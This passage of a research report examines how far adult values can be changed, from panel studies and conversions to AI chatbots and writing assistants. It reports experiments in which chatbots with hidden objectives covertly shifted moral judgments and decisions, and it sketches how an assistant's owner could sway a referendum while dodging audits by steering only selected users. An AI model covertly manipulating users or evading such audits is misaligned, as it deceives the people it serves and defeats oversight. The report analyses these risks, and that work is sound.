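If adult values are largely fixed, as the stability explanation holds, an AI companion could argue for a doctrine every evening for a year without changing its user's values much. Thought reform is a poor test of this explanation because nobody measured the prisoners' values before their arrest. Researchers have since measured the values of thousands of ordinary adults, often following the same people for ten years or more, and a few researchers have tried to change people's values.

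### How psychologists measure values

Most of this research uses the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of a series of people and rate how similar they are to each one on a six-point scale. One item begins, "Being very successful is important to her." Asking people directly what they value is not very informative, because nearly everybody will say honesty and family. A short version of the questionnaire has 21 portraits covering ten values, and the longest has 57 covering 19.

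Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other, and sorts them into four groups. *Openness to change* (independence, novelty) is opposite *conservation* (security, conformity, tradition), and *self-enhancement* (success, power) is opposite *self-transcendence* (caring for others, fairness). People who come to care more about one group usually come to care less about the opposite one.

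Some people rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores. If Anna rates security 6 and averages 5 overall, and Ben rates it 4 and averages 3, both score +1. The adjusted score measures how someone ranks a value against their other values. This suits our question, because the Party wanted Hu Wei-han to rank the Party above his father.

However, some conversions would be possible even if adults' values never changed. Father Simon, the Jesuit who came home praising thought reform, may have cared about the poor and about obedience both before and after prison, and changed only his view of which organisation deserved his obedience.

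### The same people twelve years later

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each of nine values, they ranked people by how much they cared about it and checked how well their 2008 rank predicted their later rank. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their rank, and 0 that the 2008 ranking did not predict the later one. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

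Most of the drop in the correlation from 1 to 0.44 over twelve years had already appeared after one year, when the correlation was 0.53 and few people's values could have changed much. People misread questions and answer differently depending on their mood. If all the movement in the first year was noise of this kind, the twelve-year correlation without noise would be 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83. The true figure is probably a bit lower, since some people's values presumably did change in the first year.

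The table shows each generation separately. The first column of figures compares how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The second compares where people stood relative to others of their generation.

| Generation | Each person's own ranking | Place relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Baby boomers | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Silent generation (the oldest) | 0.62 | 0.40 |

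The youngest generation changed most, but the older ones also changed somewhat. Individuals varied a lot in how much they changed. A quarter of people had a correlation below 0.47 between their own two rankings, and the lowest was −0.97, meaning that one person's ranking had almost exactly reversed. Careless answers could produce that score, so we can't count it as a conversion.

A smaller study suggests that values settle during people's twenties. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 people at ages 20, 24 and 28. The average correlation between one test and the next was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

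Values keep changing after 30, though. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used 18 years of data on German peace activists and 26 years of data on the general population. All four groups of values kept changing up to about age 40. As people got older, they generally cared more about other people and about security and tradition, and less about success and power. Some of this presumably happens because people have children and stop competing for promotions. Because these changes run in a common direction, they can happen without altering how people rank relative to one another.

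### How much of the change lasts

Someone who gives a different answer this year may have changed their mind, or may go back to the old answer next year. Sociologists can distinguish these two cases by interviewing people three times. If changes last, a person's first answer should be closer to their second than to their third, whereas if their answers just vary around a fixed view, the first should be equally close to both.

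*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, using answers from three groups of adults, each followed for four years. The fixed view fitted better in 71 percent of cases and lasting change in 16 percent, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result is some reassurance that the method works, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

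Studies that last longer than four years find more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, examined 428 measures in long-running surveys from five countries and found strong evidence that adults change persistently. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues.

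Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between adults arose during the study and how much already existed at the start. After removing short-term fluctuation, changes during the study accounted for less than 10 percent of the difference on average across 609 questions. For abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people, the share was close to zero. Change was more common in party loyalty and political ideology, especially among Americans without a college degree.

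The 609 questions cover attitudes, habits and reports of well-being as well as values, so the 10 percent figure doesn't measure values alone. It could also reflect either slight changes in many people or complete changes in a few.

### Rare change and impossible change

These studies mostly observed people whom nobody was making a special effort to change, so we can't infer from them how much such an effort could change adults' values. Similarly, among a thousand villagers who never left their valley, hardly any would learn a second language, even if most were able to. Almost all the differences in how they spoke would date from childhood.

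Vaisey and Kiley similarly warn that a view that looks settled over four years in their results could still change permanently if circumstances changed, though they suggest that the necessary circumstances are rare. Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults' views tend to stay stable because adults seldom meet a good reason to change or because they become less willing to act on one.

The example of the villagers exaggerates the point, because ordinary adults meet plenty of influences. Over twelve years they will see thousands of advertisements, argue with relatives, and perhaps divorce or lose a parent. Their values mostly survive this, which is good evidence that ordinary amounts of persuasion have little effect on them. Changing an adult's values probably requires something that daily life doesn't do.

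### Rokeach's students

The best-known attempt began at Michigan State University in the late 1960s. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked students to rank 18 values in order of importance. He then showed some of them the average ranking given by earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that those earlier students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second chart connected the ranking of equality to support for civil rights. Many students were unhappy with their own rankings when they looked at them again. Rokeach called the method *self-confrontation*. A session took well under an hour.

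More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than a control group did. Some months after the session, both groups had received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. The letter did not mention the experiment. Well over twice as many confronted students as control students joined.

In 1979 Rokeach and his colleagues put the same idea into a half-hour television programme, which they broadcast in one part of Washington State but not in a comparable city. Viewers who watched it without interruption changed their rankings and later gave more money to related causes. But they had chosen to watch the whole programme, so they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

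Critics objected that Rokeach had made his preferred answer fairly obvious, so students may have given it to please him. The dollar payments to the NAACP are the best evidence against this, though they could reflect a new attitude to civil rights rather than a new ranking of values. Critics also noted that students had learned what their peers thought and may simply have adjusted to that. In a 1994 review, the psychologist Joel Grube and colleagues accepted that self-confrontation can change values and behaviour but found that the process behind it was still uncertain.

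The most important limitation for this report is that the students moved toward a value they already approved of. Few American students in 1968 would have said they were against equality. Rokeach pointed out that they were neglecting it, which is much easier than persuading them to approve of something they rejected. Vincent's judge could not have used the method to make him value the Party, because Vincent had no neglected loyalty to it.

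### Twenty-five more experiments

Later researchers tried many other methods. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviewed 25 experiments. Some had people think about their own deaths, others had them remember being comforted by a parent, and one showed teenagers scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. Nearly all reported a change in values, usually small to medium.

The most encouraging result for a persuader comes from a 30-minute exercise. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), students read evidence that people are more helpful than most of us think, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay persuading others that helping matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. Students who did the exercise came to value helping others more, and in a second experiment they were also more willing to volunteer.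 In a third experiment there was still a difference after four weeks, but each group had only 29 students, so the size of the lasting effect is very uncertain.

The review includes only one other study with a long follow-up. In it, Japanese students imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Many of the values immediately became more important to them, but after three months the increase had lasted for only three. The review also warns that researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, which would make the methods look more reliable than they are.

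Like Rokeach, most of these researchers tried to make students more caring. But at least one team, in a 2009 experiment with 175 British students, used self-confrontation to promote each of Schwartz's four groups of values, including success and power. Promoting one group tended to weaken the opposite one. This suggests that the method can work in several directions, at least briefly.

One theory in the review, that people treat their most widely shared values as truisms, gives a reason to think a skilled arguer could change values further. Everyone around them agrees that equality is good, for example, so they have never had to defend it and have few arguments ready. Students who read an attack on equality came to view it less favourably, but those who had first written down reasons for or against it held on to it better when it was attacked. An AI that argued against someone's values every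 week would also give that person practice in defending them.

The largest effects in the review come from the study that most resembled captivity, although its participants had consented. Four Chinese volunteers lived in a sealed space-station simulator for 180 days. The importance they gave to power fell steadily, and some of their other values shifted by about two standard deviations. The study proves little because it had only four participants and no control group, but the reviewers took it as a sign that lasting change needs a long stay in a new situation.

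### Ten minutes with an AI

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a conversation with an AI can change what people value even when the AI is not trying to. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas from real requests for advice. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a third of Schwartz's long questionnaire.

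Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text about it. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main measure was how highly people ranked their own interests (openness to change and self-enhancement) relative to their ties to others (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, people who talked to an AI shifted towards their own interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the model.

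Researchers often express such a shift in standard deviations and call it *d*. The standard deviation here was 0.84, so a shift of 0.43 points gives a *d* of 0.51. Across the three models, *d* ranged from 0.37 to 0.51. A *d* of 0.5 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 31st place. People differed fairly little to begin with, so a small shift could change someone's rank this much. The shifts covered only 3 to 4 percent of the measure's range, which runs from −5 to +5.

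After the third dilemma, the difference from the control group had fallen to almost nothing. The whole session typically took under half an hour, so the effect nearly disappeared within minutes. This was partly because the control group had been drifting the same way, but the scores of people who had talked to an AI also clearly fell.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of priorities from the values that are active during a particular judgment. The AI probably drew participants' attention to the teenager's ambitions, and they still had ambition in mind when they filled in the questionnaire. The next dilemma then gave them something else to think about, so it would be wrong to say that their values changed and then changed back. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

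The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what AI can do, because the models had no goal and a longer or more persuasive conversation might have a more lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot whose goal was to change their moral judgments, and the change lasted two weeks. But a judgment about one kind of case is closer to an attitude than to a value. No AI experiment has yet shown a lasting change in how someone ranks their values.

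### Children under the Nazis

If adults are hard to change, a government might do better to start with children, and there is fairly strong evidence that this works. In 2015, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 of Germans' attitudes toward Jews. The generation that grew up under the Nazis was much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. In that generation, the share with extreme views was two to three times as high as in the whole population.

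The regime had fallen more than fifty years earlier, and these people had spent their adult lives in a country where teachers, newspapers and the law condemned what they had learned at school. None of the programmes for adults, except possibly Fushun, has had such a lasting effect on so many people.

A German ten-year-old in 1938 differed from her parents in more than age, so comparing them doesn't show that only the young can be moulded. She spent her days in a school that the Party controlled and her free time in its youth organisation, while her parents went to work and heard the propaganda on the radio. Her parents could also remember voting against Hitler or having a Jewish doctor, whereas she had no earlier political opinions.

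Prior belief mattered at every age. Voigtländer and Voth found the largest effects on children in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Another team of economists, led by Maja Adena, found that Nazi radio broadcasts increased adults' hostility to Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced it in places without one. A general loss of flexibility with age doesn't easily explain this, since adults in both kinds of place changed, but in opposite directions.

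### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new politics curriculum for high schools, one group of provinces at a time. This let the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues compare students of nearly the same age who had studied different textbooks. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books had more positive views of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed.

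Changing the textbooks was enough to change some of these teenagers' attitudes because the state already had them in a classroom and could examine them on the contents. It doesn't have the same opportunity with adults, who don't have to take a politics exam. The students were also still living in China when they answered, and we don't know what they would have said after ten years abroad.

A later experiment suggests that some of these views were easy to reverse. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting around internet censorship. The students were about twenty and had been through years of political education. Access alone had almost no effect because few of them saw a reason to use it to read foreign news. But when the researchers also paid some of them to read it for a few months, many kept reading after the payments stopped,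 and their political beliefs and attitudes changed substantially.

Age itself may matter less than it seems to. *The Structure of Value Change* found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, while age predicted change only marginally. Young people often change schools, leave home and choose a career within a few years, while a 60-year-old may go a decade without anything comparable. Panel studies would therefore find more change in young people even if people of all ages responded to such events in the same way. Older people are probably still somewhat harder to change, because a new view would have to fit with more memories and commitments.

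### Adults who converted

Religious conversion is the most obvious evidence against a fixed limit. A 2023–24 Pew Research Center survey found that about 35 percent of American adults had left the religion they grew up in. Many of them drifted away rather than converting, and an earlier Pew survey found that most people who leave do so before they are 24. Still, millions changed their religion after that age, usually without being confined.

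It is less clear how deep these changes go. In a 1999 review, the psychologist Raymond Paloutzian and his colleagues found that conversion has little effect on basic personality traits such as sociability, but can greatly change people's goals and what they think their lives are for. Such goals are close to what we call values.

In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed the first American members of the Unification Church and watched some people convert. Those who joined had usually become close friends with a member first, and had weak ties to anyone who might object. Lofland and Stark concluded that converting largely meant coming to share the opinions of one's friends.

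Something similar happened at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Most of its students in the 1930s came from wealthy, conservative families, but the teachers and the most popular older students were on the left. In 1936 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that 62 percent of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, compared with 15 percent of those in their last two years. When he followed up with many of the women about 25 years later, most were still to the left of similar women elsewhere. Many had married men and made friends who shared their views, and those who had not were more likely to have returned to their parents' politics.

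Bennington's students were about as old as Hu's classmates at the revolutionary university, and they too lived together and absorbed a political outlook from the people around them. But nobody made them confess, and they could disagree without losing their place. Because they were young, the case is weak evidence about people of fifty, but it does show that a change of outlook can last for decades after people leave the place that produced it.

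### Adults who moved

Even when people migrate, which changes nearly everything about their daily lives, some of the change in their values may be temporary. The psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues measured the values of ethnic Finns from Russia before and after they moved to Finland. At first the migrants cared less about power and achievement and more about security and the welfare of all people. A couple of years later, their values had shifted back towards where they started.

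This result is some of the best evidence for the stability explanation, because the migrants had not gone back to their old surroundings. They may have needed different priorities only while they were looking for work and a flat. Prisoners go through an even more abrupt transition, so some of what looked like conversion in a Chinese prison may have been the same kind of temporary adjustment.

Studies of people after a voluntary life transition also have to account for who chose to make it. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* sets out two possibilities, that people adopt the values of their new setting or that they choose a setting that already suits them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees that found signs of the second. Barker found the same among recruits to the Unification Church.

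### Changing one's mind about a moral question

Sometimes a large part of a country changes its mind. In 1988, only about one American in eight agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2010, nearly half did. Gallup's *Measuring Trends in Americans' Personal Values* describes a similar loosening of norms about sex and having children outside marriage since 2001. These surveys interview new people each time, so they don't directly track individuals, but older people die and younger ones replace them too slowly to explain the whole trend. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about two-thirds of the change on same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 to people changing their minds.

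Many of those people were well past their formative years, so adults can reverse a moral view that most of their society took for granted. Vaisey and Kiley mention gay rights as an issue on which individuals' answers did seem to change permanently.

But their values may have changed much less than their views. A grandmother may oppose same-sex marriage until her grandson comes out, then support it because she has always put family first. She has applied an old value to a new case, as the men at Fushun may have done.

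Chinese cadres tried to turn students' patriotism into support for the Party by telling them that anyone who loved their country should support it. An AI could search everything a user has ever told it for similar links between the user's values and the view it is promoting. Appeals to people's moral values backfired in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but the models in those experiments had no earlier conversations with the participants to draw on.

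### Friends, commitment and a different life

The adults who changed most had usually made new friends, taken on a commitment they regarded as their own, and started living differently. We can't easily tell which of these mattered, because they tend to happen together. Someone who joins a church, for example, meets its members every week, gives up drinking, and tells their old friends why.

An AI companion can supply some of the friendship, but a new convert's friends also visit him in the hospital, find him a job, and notice if he stops coming. A chatbot that approves of everything its users do may be pleasant company without giving them any social standing that they could lose. A company could get around this by having the AI send lonely users to a local group of believers.

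Commitment is harder for an outsider to produce. Users who choose a companion have not chosen a doctrine that a company has hidden inside it. If the companion argues for the doctrine openly, users who dislike it will leave. If the companion hides what it is doing, they may feel tricked when they find out and reject what they have come to believe. An AI could avoid some of this by asking questions and letting people work out the answers themselves, as Arieli and colleagues did with their essays.

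AI may have its largest effect on values indirectly, through advice about how to live. One dilemma in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a place that the person and their partner liked. Someone might discuss this choice with a chatbot before deciding. If the chatbot led them to give career slightly more weight for only ten minutes, that could still matter if they accepted the job in that time. They would then spend years among new colleagues, possibly without the partner, and their values might slowly adapt to that life. Nobody has shown that this happens. Rahman and colleagues did not check whether the AI changed which option people recommended, and a real decision about moving takes longer than an experiment.

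Even an organisation that supplies everything on the list will convert few people. The Unification Church supplied it all and gained only about four lasting members for every 10,000 people it approached, though most of the rest never attended a workshop. If an AI companion with 100 million users converted people at the same rate, it would gain 40,000 converts, though hardly any users would know one.

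## Whether control requires lasting conversion

The Party wanted Hu Wei-han to rank it above his father for the rest of his life, but someone who wants to win a referendum only needs a majority on one day. If most of what a government or company wants from people is single decisions like this, it may not need converts, and people's tendency to drift back to their old opinions is less reassuring.

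The argument has four steps:

1. People make many important decisions at one moment.
2. A shift in their views at that moment is enough to change the decision, even if it fades afterwards.
3. An assistant that people consult every day can renew the shift each time they face another decision.
4. So fading effects need not limit the assistant's influence.

A brief change of mind can be enough to obtain a vote, a signature or a breakup message, which are hard to take back. But someone who raises a child in a faith makes much the same choice again every week. Thought reformers mostly wanted this sort of sustained behaviour. For example, they wanted a cadre to carry out land reform in a remote village with nobody watching. A change that lasts an evening is useless for that unless the persuader goes to the village too. Even a vote often isn't decided at one moment, since many people settle on a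 party long before election day.

### Five minutes on a moral question

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short conversation can change a moral judgment. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong read about events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again.

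For four of the eight events, the chatbot argued against the participant's first rating. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Its instructions were to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four events, a second chatbot made small talk, for example about whether cats or dogs are better.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
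|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate effect is probably real, but the two-week result is weaker than it looks. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, because some are extreme by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the small-talk events that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings had not moved just after the conversation, but two weeks later they had fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings had also narrowed, so some of the lasting change might have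 happened without any persuasion.

Participants found the persuasive and small-talk chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but they didn't ask participants directly, and people can like a chatbot even when they notice that it disagrees with them. The similar ratings do suggest that five minutes of persuasion barely reduced how much people liked the chatbot, and they would need to like it to come back the next day.

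The changes in moral judgment mostly did not extend to what people wanted done about the offence. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, people thought the act less immoral but did not want a significantly lighter punishment.

### From a judgment to a decision

The second step of the argument requires people to act on the shifted view. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. People rated the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without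 advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the evidence that advice made no difference is only weak to moderate.

One likely reason is that nobody had told the AI to persuade. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It seems to have adjusted to what each person already wanted.

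AI systems with a goal have changed people's decisions, as the AI did in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues when it asked people to donate to charity. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. An assistant can therefore sway a decision in the moment, but probably only if somebody sets it up to do so.

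### Opinionated writing assistants

Writing assistants can influence people without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. The model affected what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

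In March 2026 a team that included Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the earlier study, published two more experiments, with over 2,500 participants in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that a biased model completed people's sentences as they wrote about questions such as the death penalty. Their views moved almost half a point in the direction of the model's bias on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

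One possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. Even a person who rejects a suggestion has spent time thinking about the model's argument instead of their own. This would also fit a finding Rahman and colleagues mention, that an interactive assistant shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text.

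These effects matter most when the text itself is the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resident who values a local forest but is short of time, and has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft is too favourable to the developer and the resident submits it, officials will count it as written, even if the resident no longer agrees with it the next morning.

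### How often people ask an AI what is right

An assistant can renew its influence only if people keep bringing it the relevant decisions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12 percent said they never did. The sample was small, and its members had signed up for a study of AI advice.

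Companies can use real conversations to measure how often people ask AI what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and used a model to identify such requests. They appeared in about 6 percent of the remaining conversations. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent.

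Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for cases where users let the AI decide what is right, which is different from asking it for advice. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. The grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

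| How far the user hands over value judgments | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild: occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate: regularly lets the AI settle what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe: systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2 percent of conversations. Severe cases are rare, at about 0.048 percent, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them daily. Users typically asked the AI to judge someone in their lives, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the answer with little pushback. They asked for nearly all of these judgments, and the AI was not pursuing its own agenda.

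Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for distorted values, since a transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand. They found no conversation in which a user's value judgment had demonstrably become distorted, but they could have detected this only if the user said so in the same chat. The study also counted conversations rather than people, so the severe cases may have come mostly from a small group who returned every day. In that case, an assistant could renew its influence over that group very effectively and over almost nobody else.

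Most users seem to keep more control than this. A Stanford team with access to summaries of Anthropic's usage data found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). In nearly three-quarters, though, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote.

Even if half of the effect fades overnight, daily conversations could keep a person some way from their original view for as long as the conversations continue. But when Velez and colleagues tried eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income, it had almost no effect, mainly because the topic hardly ever came up. A person who is about to vote on basic income might well raise it themselves, and one conversation the evening before the vote could then be enough, without the preceding weeks of persuasion.

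### A close referendum

Suppose the plan to clear the forest goes to a referendum with a million voters, and would lose by 49 percent to 51. The developer controls a popular assistant, and some voters ask it for advice the night before. The table shows the final share voting yes if the assistant raises support among those voters by 2 or 10 percentage points.

| Share of voters who ask the assistant | Yes vote with a 2 pp shift | Yes vote with a 10 pp shift |
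|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.1% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 100% | 51.0% | 59.0% |

To win, the developer needs more than half of all voters to ask the assistant if the shift is 2 percentage points, but just over a tenth if the shift is 10 points.

These are shifts in votes, but most experiments measure shifts in ratings. If voters' support for the plan were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up by 2 points, about 2 percent would cross the midpoint and change their vote. If only a tenth of voters had ratings between 40 and 60, the same shift would change about 1 percent of votes. On a question where nearly everyone has a firm view, even a large average shift in ratings could change few votes.

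Now suppose an environmental group has an equally persuasive assistant. If each assistant reaches 30 percent of voters and shifts their support by 10 percentage points, 30,000 people switch in each direction and the plan still loses with 49 percent. If the group's assistant reaches only 10 percent of voters, the plan wins with 51 percent. Competing persuaders therefore cancel out only if they are about equally effective, reach about the same number of people and want opposite things. The owners of all the leading assistants might want the same result, for example, in a referendum on taxing AI companies.

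Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is about right for the state in 2016. Donald Trump won it by some 44,000 votes, so about 22,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result there. But Trump would still have won the presidency without Pennsylvania. A persuader would also have to know in advance which state would be close, or influence people in all of them.

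### Governments that settled for conformity

Some governments have ruled for decades without converting most of their citizens. In a 1978 essay, the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care what it says, but he displays it because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he refused. Soviet-led troops had crushed Czechoslovakia's reform movement in 1968, and the government that followed stayed in power until 1989 with widespread obedience of this kind.

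The political scientist Lisa Wedeen found that hardly anyone in Syria believed the official propaganda that called President Hafez al-Assad the country's "premier pharmacist". She argued that the absurdity of such claims helped the government, because people who repeated them showed one another that they would obey. The Assad family ruled until December 2024.

These governments were vulnerable to sudden revolt in a way that a government with sincere supporters would not be. Kuran, who studied preference falsification, explained the sudden revolutions of 1989 by how many other protesters each person needed to see before joining in. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. The first will protest alone, the second needs to see one other protester, the third needs to see two, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person instead needs to see two others, only the first protests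 and the government looks popular, although all ten people dislike it as much as before.

In Leipzig, weekly protests grew from about a thousand people in early September 1989 to around 70,000 on October 9, when the police did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. People had learned how many others agreed with them, but they had also seen that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send troops. If it had been willing to, the larger crowds might only have led to more deaths.

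Influence through an assistant would not collapse in the same way. Havel's greengrocer knew all along that he didn't believe the sign. But a voter whose assistant has talked them into supporting the plan for one evening does believe in it that evening, so they aren't hiding any opposition that a signal could bring into the open. An AI system could also help a government that relies on conformity by telling each citizen who asks that hardly anyone supports the protesters. That would work less well on people who can see the crowd for themselves.

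### Keeping people's trust

Renewed influence ends when people stop using the assistant, and pressuring them gives them a reason to stop. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, even a few persuasive remarks made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. In the lottery experiment, the more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. An owner who wants to keep users therefore has to make the assistant agree with them most of the time and disagree only on the few decisions the owner cares about.

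Users' approval is not a reliable safeguard. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. According to Anthropic's summary, approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Such users may trust the assistant less next time, but they have already sent the message.

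People judge the reasons they get. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it poorly. This judgment protects people less against a skilled persuader than against a clumsy one.

Exposing the influence can be difficult. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim, such as getting people to spend more. When the researchers ran existing methods for detecting manipulative language on the conversations, the scores did not correspond to how much people's beliefs had changed. A regulator who searched for manipulative wording could therefore miss the conversations that changed beliefs the most.

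But a regulator could look for the influence across many chats instead of in individual ones. Researchers could pose as thousands of different voters, ask the assistant about the forest, and check whether its answers lean one way. An owner could evade this test by steering only selected users, but would then influence fewer votes. Employees who know about the steering could also expose it, or the assistant's instructions could leak. After a scandal like that, many people would probably switch to a competitor, if they had one.

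People can also reconsider. Rahman and colleagues found that the shift they measured in people's value priorities had nearly vanished by the next task, so even a short delay before a decision might remove some kinds of influence. European Union law already lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days. Governments could add delays to other decisions, for instance by asking people to confirm a large donation a week later. The delay would help less if the donor asked the same assistant again before confirming.
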